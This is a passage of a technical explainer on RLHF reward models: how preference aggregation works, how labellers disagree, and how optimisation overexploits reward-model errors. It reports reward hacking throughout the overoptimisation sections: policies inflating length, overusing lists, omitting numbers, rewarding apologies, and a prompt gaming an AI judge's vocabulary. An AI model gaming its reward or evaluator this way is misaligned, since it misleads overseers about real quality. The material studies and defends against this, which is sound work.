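| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.70 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.20 | 0 |

B now has the highest score, although 60% of people still prefer A to B and nobody has changed their mind. If the developer had added a slightly worse copy of A instead, A's lead over B would have grown from 0.41 to 1.24.

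This happens because, at the lowest possible loss, the scores predict each answer's observed average win rate exactly, and that rate is its Borda count. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the scores and the Borda counts rank the answers in the same order. The theorem assumes unlimited data, labellers who compare every pair equally often, and a reward model that can give any answer any score.

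The developer's choice of which answers to show can therefore decide which one ranks first. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) mentions one remedy, a reweighted Bradley-Terry loss that is robust to near-copies. Labellers can also influence the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 60% falsely ranked C above B, B's Borda count would fall to 0.40 and A would win with 0.60.

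The Borda count can also be read as an average percentile. B's percentile for each person is the share of the other answers that they like less than B. This is one half for the 60% and 1 for the 40%, so the average is 0.70. The Borda count settles the problem of units by convention, because moving an answer from the bottom of the list to the top counts the same for everyone, however much they care.

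Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the scores rank answers by average value if people's disagreement is the same kind of random noise around every answer's average. The ranking can be wrong when some answers divide people more than others, as B does here. They also prove that no method can always recover the order of the averages from comparisons alone. In the 60/40 example, if the 40% valued B at 0.1 instead of 10, B's average would be 0.04, well below A's, but every comparison would come out the same.

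Regression on ratings would recover the average rating, which is informative only if raters use the scale the same way. Averaging also gives people with extreme views more influence. That would help the students who need the grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

### Reward models that predict a spread

Their own proposal is a distributional reward model, which gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. In the simpler version, the model predicts a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each answer, and the probability that people prefer $a$ to $b$ is

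$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{s_a^2 + s_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version, the categorical model, predicts a probability for each of several fixed score levels.

One pair of answers isn't enough to determine the spread. A 60/40 split fits equally well with a difference in means of 0.25 and a combined spread of 1, or a difference of 2.5 and a spread of 10. The model has to estimate the spread from the results of comparing similar answers with many others.

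The test used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness labels. The reward model didn't receive the criterion behind each label, so it was hidden context. To measure its effect, the team calculated how much of the total variation in scores came from differences between the answers' means:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\mu)}{\mathrm{Var}(\mu) + \mathbb{E}[s^2]}.$$

They also tested ordinary reward models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The last column shows how often the harmful answer scored higher than a safe one.

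| Training labels | $r^2$, distributional model | Harmful answer scored higher, ordinary model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.89 | 52.4% |
| Harmlessness | 0.77 | 3.7% |
| Both | 0.53 | 25.1% |

The distributional model's predictions thus reflected the conflict, although the model had no information about it. The team then ranked answers by the bottom 1% of their predicted range, which penalises answers that some labels favour and others don't. With the categorical model, this lowered the share of harmful answers that scored higher from 32.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. Part of that drop only offset the categorical model's higher starting rate, since the ordinary model's rate was 25.1%. The experiment compared existing answers and didn't train a policy.

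### Majority cycles

People with consistent preferences can produce majority preferences that no single ranking fits. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. These majorities fail the cycle test, although nobody was careless or changed their mind. Bradley-Terry fitting gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

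When majorities don't form a cycle, one might expect the scores to follow them. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, check this with two requirements from the theory of voting:

- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one answer to another, it must rank higher.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if some ranking agrees with the majority on every pair, the method must return that ranking.

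The example with the clumsy copy of B violates majority consistency, because the majorities rank the answers A, B, C but the fitted scores rank them B, A, C. It satisfies Pareto optimality, because everyone prefers B to C and B scores higher than C. Earlier work had proved that Pareto optimality always holds if the reward model can give each answer any score.

Ge and colleagues show that Bradley-Terry fitting can violate both requirements when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, as it is when a developer freezes the language model and trains only the last layer. This can happen even if everyone provides a complete ranking, and the same is true of almost any other convex loss.

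The proof uses answers with two features. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ have features (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). If 60% of people rank them in that order and 40% in reverse, the best-fitting weights are about 0.27 for the first feature and 0 for the second. Now add a near-copy of each answer. The copy of $c$ has features (−0.01, 0.005), and everyone prefers it to $c$. Because the two are so similar, no reasonable weights would separate their scores by much, so this pair has almost no influence on the fit. The weights stay close to 0.27 and 0, and the copy scores slightly below $c$ against everyone's wishes. Each person's own ranking still fits a weighted sum, with weights of 1 and 4 for the majority and −1 and 0 for the minority. (The paper gives the majority weights of 1 and 1, which would put the copy below $c$, but the proof works with 1 and 4.)

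Violating Pareto optimality is hard to defend. Majority consistency is more debatable, because in the original 60/40 example it requires A to win no matter how much the minority values B. The result also describes a worst case. Developers usually train the whole network, which can learn features that separate the two answers better.

Ge and colleagues construct a rule that meets both requirements, which they present as a theoretical result. The rule fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers only the answers that a weighted sum can place there without overruling a unanimous preference, and it picks the one that beats the most rivals by majority. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reports a practical algorithm that violates the two requirements less often than Bradley-Terry fitting does, on both artificial and real data.

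### What a gap near zero can mean

Answers in a majority cycle can get equal scores, as they would if people were indifferent, even though everyone in the example has a definite preference on every pair. A score gap near zero can also mean that the reward model had too little relevant training data to tell the answers apart. Collecting many labels for the same pair helps to distinguish these cases, and so can an ensemble of reward models that each represent a different point of view.

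| Reason for the small gap | Labels from many people | Score gaps in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| People are indifferent | ties, or choices that change on a second try | small in every reward model |
| People are split | firm choices on both sides | large, but in opposite directions |
| The model is unsure | often clear agreement | may not match the labels |

Halpern and colleagues train such ensembles to be pairwise calibrated. Each reward model has a weight, and for every pair of answers, the models that score one answer higher should have a total weight equal to the share of annotators who prefer it. In the 60/40 example, two models are enough, one with weight 0.6 that scores A higher and one with weight 0.4 that scores B higher. In the majority cycle, three models with equal weights reproduce every two-thirds majority exactly, which no single set of scores can do.

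Calibration in this sense depends only on which answer each model scores higher. It distinguishes an unsure model from a split population, because the predicted shares have to match those of real annotators. But people who choose at random out of indifference produce shares near 50%, as a split population does. To tell these two cases apart, a developer has to look at the size of each model's score gap or ask annotators whether they have a clear preference.

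An ensemble doesn't need many members. If a developer could copy the preferences of $k$ randomly chosen people, the expected squared error in the predicted share of people who prefer one response to another would be at most $1/(4k)$, or 0.025 for ten people. Real annotators judge too few pairs for this, so Halpern and colleagues add one reward model at a time, training each on the errors left by the previous ones. In tests on four datasets, ensembles of two to four models had a lower squared error than any single model that always sides with the majority could achieve.

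A model that sides fully with the majority is a weak baseline. On a 60/40 pair, it predicts 100%, a squared error of 0.16, while an ordinary Bradley-Terry model with a reward gap of 0.41 predicts 60% and has no error. The better argument for an ensemble is that a developer can train a separate policy on each member, then show users several answers, let them choose a policy, or sample from the policies in proportion to their weights. However, the members may not correspond to real groups of people, because many different mixtures of preferences produce the same percentages.

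### How much labellers disagree

*Diverging Preferences* found that annotators clearly disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. It traced most of the disagreement in samples of these pairs to differences in taste or to unclear prompts. Answer length contributed to the disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample, while errors in the answers contributed in 14% and 24%.

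*Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang et al., 2026) found that annotators disagreed on 45.6% of MultiPref pairs, counting every pair with at least one vote for each answer, however slight the preference. In HelpSteer2, 43.5% of answers had helpfulness ratings at least two points apart on a 0-to-4 scale. But annotators agreed fully about harmlessness in 87% of cases, perhaps because neither answer was harmful in most of them.

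Some of this disagreement would remain if a single person had labelled everything. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer only 68% of the time. Someone with an 80% chance of preferring one particular answer each time would be about that consistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared each person's scores for answers to similar prompts. In PRISM, a preference dataset with 1,500 participants, the typical annotator's scores differed by 15 points or more on over half of those prompt pairs. The prompts were not identical, so some of the differences may have been justified.

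Other datasets can't show disagreement. Anthropic's preference data and PRISM have one annotator per prompt, according to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025). HelpSteer2 originally came with only average ratings, according to *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025).

Disagreement can also be missed when the answers people choose between are too similar. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between answers written to express different values, such as religious or secular comfort for someone who is grieving. People's choices varied widely within every country. But 21 language models answering in English almost always favoured secular values and self-expression, and their answers covered only 41% of people's preferences. Among four answers sampled from one model, there was usually none that expressed traditional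 values, so labellers who wanted one could not choose it. Asking a model to write four answers with diverse values raised the share of prompts with a traditional option from 15% to 60%.

### How reward models score contested pairs

If small gaps reliably marked contested pairs, developers could find those pairs without collecting more labels. *Diverging Preferences* tested this by measuring how often a contested pair had a smaller gap than a pair with high agreement. Guessing would give 50%. Ordinary reward models scored between 40% and 49%, so a small gap was, if anything, a sign of agreement. The paper's own distributional models scored 58 to 65%, and the version that predicts a mean and a spread chose preferred answers as accurately as ordinary models did. A model trained with Siththaranjan and colleagues' loss scored 55 to 57% on the same test, but it chose the preferred answer only 53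 to 57% of the time, about 10 percentage points below ordinary models.

Wang and colleagues' diffusion reward model, which draws 32 scores for each answer from a learned distribution, also tracks disagreement to some extent. Its scores formed separate clusters for 63% of the answers that had both low and high helpfulness ratings, but also for 38% of answers with nearly unanimous ratings. Separate clusters are therefore only a weak sign that people disagree about a particular answer.

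For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 25 judgements per item on answers to open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time. Scores from six leading reward models correlated less with the average human rating where annotators disagreed, and also where answers were about equally good. Both drops are partly statistical, because averages are less precise when ratings vary more, and correlations shrink when answers hardly differ in quality. In practice, though, a reward model may still score one of two equally popular answers much higher, and training will then favour it.

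### One score as a policy choice

A developer may still have good reasons to use a single score. Some disagreements need one consistent response. *Diverging Preferences* gives the examples of refusing whenever any user thinks the model should refuse, and asking for clarification whenever a request is ambiguous. Labellers then apply that rule instead of their own taste, and a labeller who departs from it has made a mistake. Halpern and colleagues also accept that on highly contested or sensitive issues, a neutral answer is often safer than one that mirrors the population.

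Some evidence suggests that clear annotation rules make better reward models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that in early experiments, mixing pairs with opposite preferences led reward models to rely on superficial cues such as text format. Writing down what each preference was about helped avoid such conflicts, and clear annotation guidelines improved results on every benchmark tested. But the benchmarks mostly have one correct answer per prompt, so they favour reward models trained on consistent labels.

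An evaluator that follows majority preferences can give a consistent policy a low score. *Diverging Preferences* examined the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark with an AI judge. When one model complied with a request and another refused, the judge always chose the one that complied. In five of six cases, it also chose the other response over one that asked the user for clarification.

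*Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites work that treats merging preferences as a value judgement, not a neutral technical step. Pooling everyone's comparisons is also a policy, which depends on who the labellers happen to be and which answers they see. The company with the college chatbot could instead tell its labellers to prefer answers that mention financial aid a student might need. Labels from wealthy students who would rather skip that information would then count as errors. A high reward score would mean that an answer follows the company's instruction, even if most of its customers would have preferred a different answer.

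## What a rising reward means during optimisation

Suppose all of a language model's answers to a prompt have a quality of 0, and a reward model scores each one with an error that is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. A single answer's average score is 0, which matches its quality. If a developer samples four answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, its score is +1 unless all four errors are negative, which happens one time in 16. The chosen answer's average score is therefore 0.875, but its quality is still 0.

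### Why selection favours upward errors

When answers differ in quality, a high score can come from a good answer, an upward error or both. Say that quality and error are independent, that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the score is their sum. This reward model orders 75% of random pairs correctly, which is respectable. Best-of-n sampling then gives these averages for the chosen answer:

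| Answers sampled | Score | Quality | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 64 | 3.31 | 1.66 | 1.66 |

Half of every increase in the score is error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the general formula for normally distributed quality $q$ and error $e$. If both average 0, an answer with score $r$ has an expected quality of

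$$\mathbb{E}[q \mid r] = r \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(q)}{\mathrm{Var}(q)+\mathrm{Var}(e)}.$$

If the errors were half as large, their variance would be a quarter of the variance in quality, and 80% of the increase in reward would come from better quality. In either case the reward rises more than quality, but a higher score still means a better answer on average. Quality can fall while the score rises only if the errors follow a different pattern, for example if they are largest on answers that the policy rarely gave before optimisation.

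### The gold-model experiment

Tracking true quality during optimisation would take a huge number of human judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, with the higher-scoring answer in each pair marked as preferred. The team held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

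The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Two simple curves fitted the gold score $R$ well. With $d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they are

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where RL stands for reinforcement learning. Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted coefficients, which differ between the two methods and between proxies ($\beta$ is not the KL penalty weight). The starting model has a gold score of 0. The team chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.

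Setting the slope to zero gives the peak of each curve. The coefficients in this table are invented:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficients | $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0.25$ | $\alpha = 0.6$, $\beta = 0.2$ |
| Position of the peak | $d = \alpha/2\beta = 2$ | $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1} \approx 7.4$ |
| KL divergence at the peak | 4 | 55 |
| Gold score at the peak | 1.0 | 1.5 |
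| KL divergence at which the whole gain is gone | 16 | 403 |

For best-of-n, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the peak in the example is at about 147 samples. If a developer went on to thousands of samples, the proxy score would keep improving while the answers got worse.

Gao and colleagues link the two coefficients to two kinds of error. Ordinary noise, as in the normal example, makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score, which affects $\alpha$, but it can't make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall, and most of $\beta$, to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps.

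Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and more training data also helped. A larger policy gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Adding a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence without raising the gold score, so it had much the same effect as stopping earlier, though the team warns that this may depend on the training settings.

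A gold model is an imperfect stand-in for people. Unlike people, it always gives the same pair the same label. More importantly, whatever it scores highly counts as good by definition. If human labellers prefer answers that only look correct, a real policy can learn to produce them, and the gold score can't measure that harm. The gold and proxy models are all GPT-3 models, so they may share mistakes that a person would notice. Once the policy's answers have become strange, the gold model's scores for them are extrapolations too. The curves are good evidence that optimisation can undo its own gains, but a developer can't use them to find the KL divergence at which human judges would see the decline.

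### What ensembles change

If different reward models make different mistakes, an answer that exploits one of them should score less well with the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with open models and made a quarter of the labels wrong to imitate human disagreement. They trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds, then combined their scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance among the five.

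In best-of-n with up to 12,500 samples, using the ensemble's lowest score or applying a variance penalty led to no overoptimisation. Using the plain average led to overoptimisation when the labels were noisy. Compared with single proxies, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. In reinforcement learning, the lowest-score and variance-penalty methods also needed a small KL penalty to prevent overoptimisation. A single proxy needed a KL penalty 20 times as large, which limited how much the policy improved.

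*Helping or Herding?*, which used human preference labels, found less encouraging results. The team trained 25 reward models for each task and size, from five language models that differed only in their pretraining seeds. The reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test pairs, but two with different pretraining picked different best answers out of 16 more than half the time. Ensembles with different pretraining worked best. On summaries, the largest such ensemble won 90% of comparisons with the starting model, as judged by a bigger reward model, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single model.

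Yet some exploits worked against every reward model in the ensemble. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained lists. After training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers did. Policies trained on summary quality doubled the length of their summaries, and policies trained on factual consistency left out numbers, which avoids getting them wrong.

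Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, set out the limit mathematically. If $J$ reward models have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of their average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right).$$

Adding members shrinks the first term, but the second approaches $\rho$. In the earlier normal example with 16 samples, the chosen answer had a quality of 1.25 and an error of 1.25. Averaging five reward models with independent errors would raise the quality to 1.61 and reduce the error to 0.32. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, the quality would be 1.40 and the error 0.84, and even infinitely many members would leave an error of 0.72.

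Disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble can't reveal an error they all share. If they all overrate an answer by 2 points, their scores are the same as if the answer really were 2 points better. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble with a shared bias still converges, but to the policy that suits their biased average score.

Afrin and Shihab used five evaluator models to choose among 32 answers from a very weak language model to each of 120 school mathematics problems. About 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32. Choosing the answer with the highest average score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, compared with about 7% when using a single evaluator. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the scores gave clearly better results than the plain average.

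### Where the errors lie and how the policy is optimised

Two reward models with equally large errors can do very different amounts of damage. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) shows this with an exact example in which a policy can give five answers and two faulty scores, A and B, stand in for the true reward.

| Answer | Starting probability | True reward | Score A | Score B |
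|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Each score overrates one answer by 0.90. Score A's largest error is on the rarest answer and score B's is on the most common one. The starting policy has an average true reward of 0.31. Best-of-n with score A gives:

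| Answers sampled | Average score A | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

With a few samples, selecting by score A mostly picks answer c, which is the best one, but with many samples it picks answer e. With score B, the true reward falls from the start and is nearly zero by eight samples, because eight samples almost always include answer a.

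However, Score B is easier to catch, because the usual accuracy test would show that it orders only 21% of random pairs of different answers correctly. Score A orders 94% correctly. Its errors involve answers that are too rare at the start to affect its accuracy much, and these errors matter only once optimisation has made those answers common.

The true reward also depends on the optimisation method. In KL-regularised training on score A, it peaks at about 0.67 as the penalty weakens, then falls to 0.40 at the weakest penalty in the example. Wahi also models a change of prompt as a limited shift along one direction, from answer a towards answer e. This shift can't make the policy give only answer e, and the true reward ends at 0.60. But with score B, the same method lowers the true reward to 0.04. A restricted method gives little protection when the error is on an answer that the policy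 already gives often.

The example involves no language model, and real policies don't choose among five answers. But Wahi cites a real case from prompt optimisation, in which a new prompt raised the share of explanations that an AI judge passed from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge rewarded. The system's precision at identifying defects did not improve.

One way to weaken best-of-n is to choose among the sampled answers at random, with higher-scoring answers more likely to be chosen. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) find in theory and experiments that this reduces overoptimisation, especially when the reward model is poor.

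Some reward model errors help the policy improve. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that often gives a mediocre answer with a true reward of 0.8 and rarely gives the best answer, which has a reward of 1. All other answers get −1. When trained on these true rewards, the policy moves almost all its probability to the mediocre answer, because it samples that answer much more often, and stays there for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1 as well, the policy goes directly to the best answer.

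Shang and colleagues therefore changed the accuracy measure to exclude errors that should be harmless, such as errors on answers scoring below the policy's average. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each. The new measure usually predicted the resulting gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

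### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the gaps between scores, which reinforcement learning depends on. The algorithm makes an answer more likely if it scores above the policy's average and less likely if it scores below, in proportion to the difference. Scores of 0.02, 0.01 and −0.005 put three answers in the same order as 2.0, 1.0 and −0.5, but at the same learning rate they barely change the policy.

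Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to a policy's own answers to a prompt. It equals half the average squared score gap between two such answers:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big)^2\Big].$$

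The time needed for any given improvement provably grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the average reward variance. A thousandfold drop in variance makes this minimum time ten times as long, however accurate the reward model is.

Multiplying all of a reward model's scores by 2 would quadruple their variance, so the team put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. On that scale, low variance means that a reward model gives similar scores to the answers this policy tends to produce, though it may give widely different scores to another policy's answers.

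In the main experiment, ArmoRM supplied the true reward. The team trained five reward models that ordered between 59% and 66% of the policy's own answer pairs correctly, with variances from 0.31 to 0.63. They made a sixth by compressing the gaps in the true reward without changing the order, which gave perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.11. The policy trained on the sixth model improved much more slowly than those trained on less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the data, one of the imperfect reward models worked better than the true reward. The table shows correlations with the gains after one pass.

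| Property of the reward model | Gain in its own score | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on the policy's own answers | −0.76 | −0.28 |
| Accuracy on other answers | −0.93 | −0.51 |
| Average of variance and accuracy | 0.68 | 0.94 |

The negative correlations don't mean that accuracy is harmful, because they come from only a handful of reward models, one of which the team had deliberately made accurate and slow. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the imperfect reward models and sometimes fell. A perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-n.

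In a second experiment, the team trained several policies with four public reward models. RM-Gemma-2B had the lowest benchmark score but the highest reward variance for every policy, and the reward it assigned rose the most during training. The true reward did not rise correspondingly, because the reward model was inaccurate. A steep reward curve shows that the reward model gives the policy's answers widely different scores, but it doesn't guarantee that the model ranks them correctly.

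### Good correlation, poor choices

Correlation with human or reference ratings takes the size of differences into account, unlike accuracy, but when it is calculated across answers to many prompts, it can reflect agreement about the prompts instead of the answers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Across all answers, its scores correlated at 0.47 with reference ratings. Subtracting each prompt's average from both reduced the correlation to 0.27.

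Only the second figure matters for choosing an answer. The judge's favourite was the best of the four 31.6% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. Landesberg also reports recovery, the share of the possible improvement over a random choice that the judge achieves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{quality of the judge's choice} - \text{quality of a random choice}}{\text{quality of the best answer} - \text{quality of a random choice}}.$$

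It was 21%. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference ratings, so the two could agree fairly well overall without agreeing on which answer to a prompt was best.

Ties made the judge's selections worse. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and it gave two answers to the same prompt the same score 67% of the time. If four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and the judge scores them all the same, the choice is random and the average quality of the chosen answer is 0.74 rather than 0.90. Asking the judge to compare two answers directly raised recovery on 7,000 pairs from 21% to 61%. With four answers and a fixed token budget, however, direct comparison did worse than scoring each answer separately.

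Reward models with continuous scores rarely produce exact ties, so ties are mostly a problem for AI judges. The difference between the two correlations is more general, and it appeared with all five judges in a smaller test, where recovery ranged from 19% for Llama-3.3-70B to 69% for GPT-5.2. Easy test data can hide the problem. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, GPT-5's overall correlation rose to 0.82 and its recovery to 67%, although it was no better at choosing among the original four answers.

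### Checks that make a rising reward informative

The most convenient check is to score the policy's answers with a second reward model not used in the optimisation. Anthropic did this in 2022, using two reward models trained on separate halves of its preference data. Both scores rose during training, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. This gap probably understated the problem, because reward models with the same pretraining share some of the errors that optimisation favours. In *Helping or Herding?*, when one reward model selected the answers, others with the same pretraining scored them higher than those with different pretraining did. Scoring with a general language model that had not been trained on the preference data also revealed more overoptimisation than scoring with a large reward model that had.

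A held-out reward model has errors of its own. Afrin and Shihab compared two such models from different model families. The models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on mathematics problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one model was unreliable on the latter. For tasks with checkable answers, a program that tests correctness is a better check than a held-out reward model.

For open-ended tasks, developers need new human comparisons of answers from the current policy and the starting model to the same prompts. These comparisons also test whether the reward model is calibrated on the current policy's answers. If the score gaps predict that people will prefer the new answers 80% of the time but they do so only 60% of the time, much of the apparent gain is error. People can be fooled as well. In the authorship experiment, they preferred explanations that often pointed to signs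 of a human author in AI-written texts. Raters therefore need enough time and information to notice such mistakes.

The new comparisons can also go into training a new reward model. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit by assuming that the coefficients stay the same in every round and that the distances $d$ add up. Splitting a total distance $d$ into $k$ rounds, each with a new reward model, then raises the final gold score by

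$$\beta\, d \log k.$$

With the invented coefficients for reinforcement learning and $d = 7.4$, four rounds would raise the gold score from 1.5 to 3.5. That estimate is probably too optimistic, and the team says the formula must fail beyond some number of rounds. The gain also comes only from reducing the errors behind $\beta$, since new rounds do not reduce the ordinary noise that affects $\alpha$.

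Within one training method, reporting KL divergence beside the reward helps a developer choose when to stop and compare runs at the same KL divergence. Such comparisons don't work across methods, because reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar gain. A small KL divergence also doesn't rule out exploitation. In another of Wahi's examples, three answers are equally likely and equally worthless, but the second scores 1 and the others 0. Changing the probabilities to 70%, 15% and 15% gives a KL divergence of 0.28 and lowers the average score from 0.33 to 0.15. Changing them to 33%, 40% and 27% gives a KL divergence of 0.013 and raises the average score to 0.40, which is all error because every answer is worthless.

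Finally, someone has to read the highest-scoring answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. A reader would soon notice a policy that kept apologising, but the average reward would rise as if training were going well. Once a reader has spotted a pattern, a developer can count how often it appears in the preference data and at regular points during training, as *Helping or Herding?* did with lists. If labellers chose answers with the pattern no more often than answers without it, and the policy uses it more often as the reward rises, the reward model is probably favouring the pattern by mistake.
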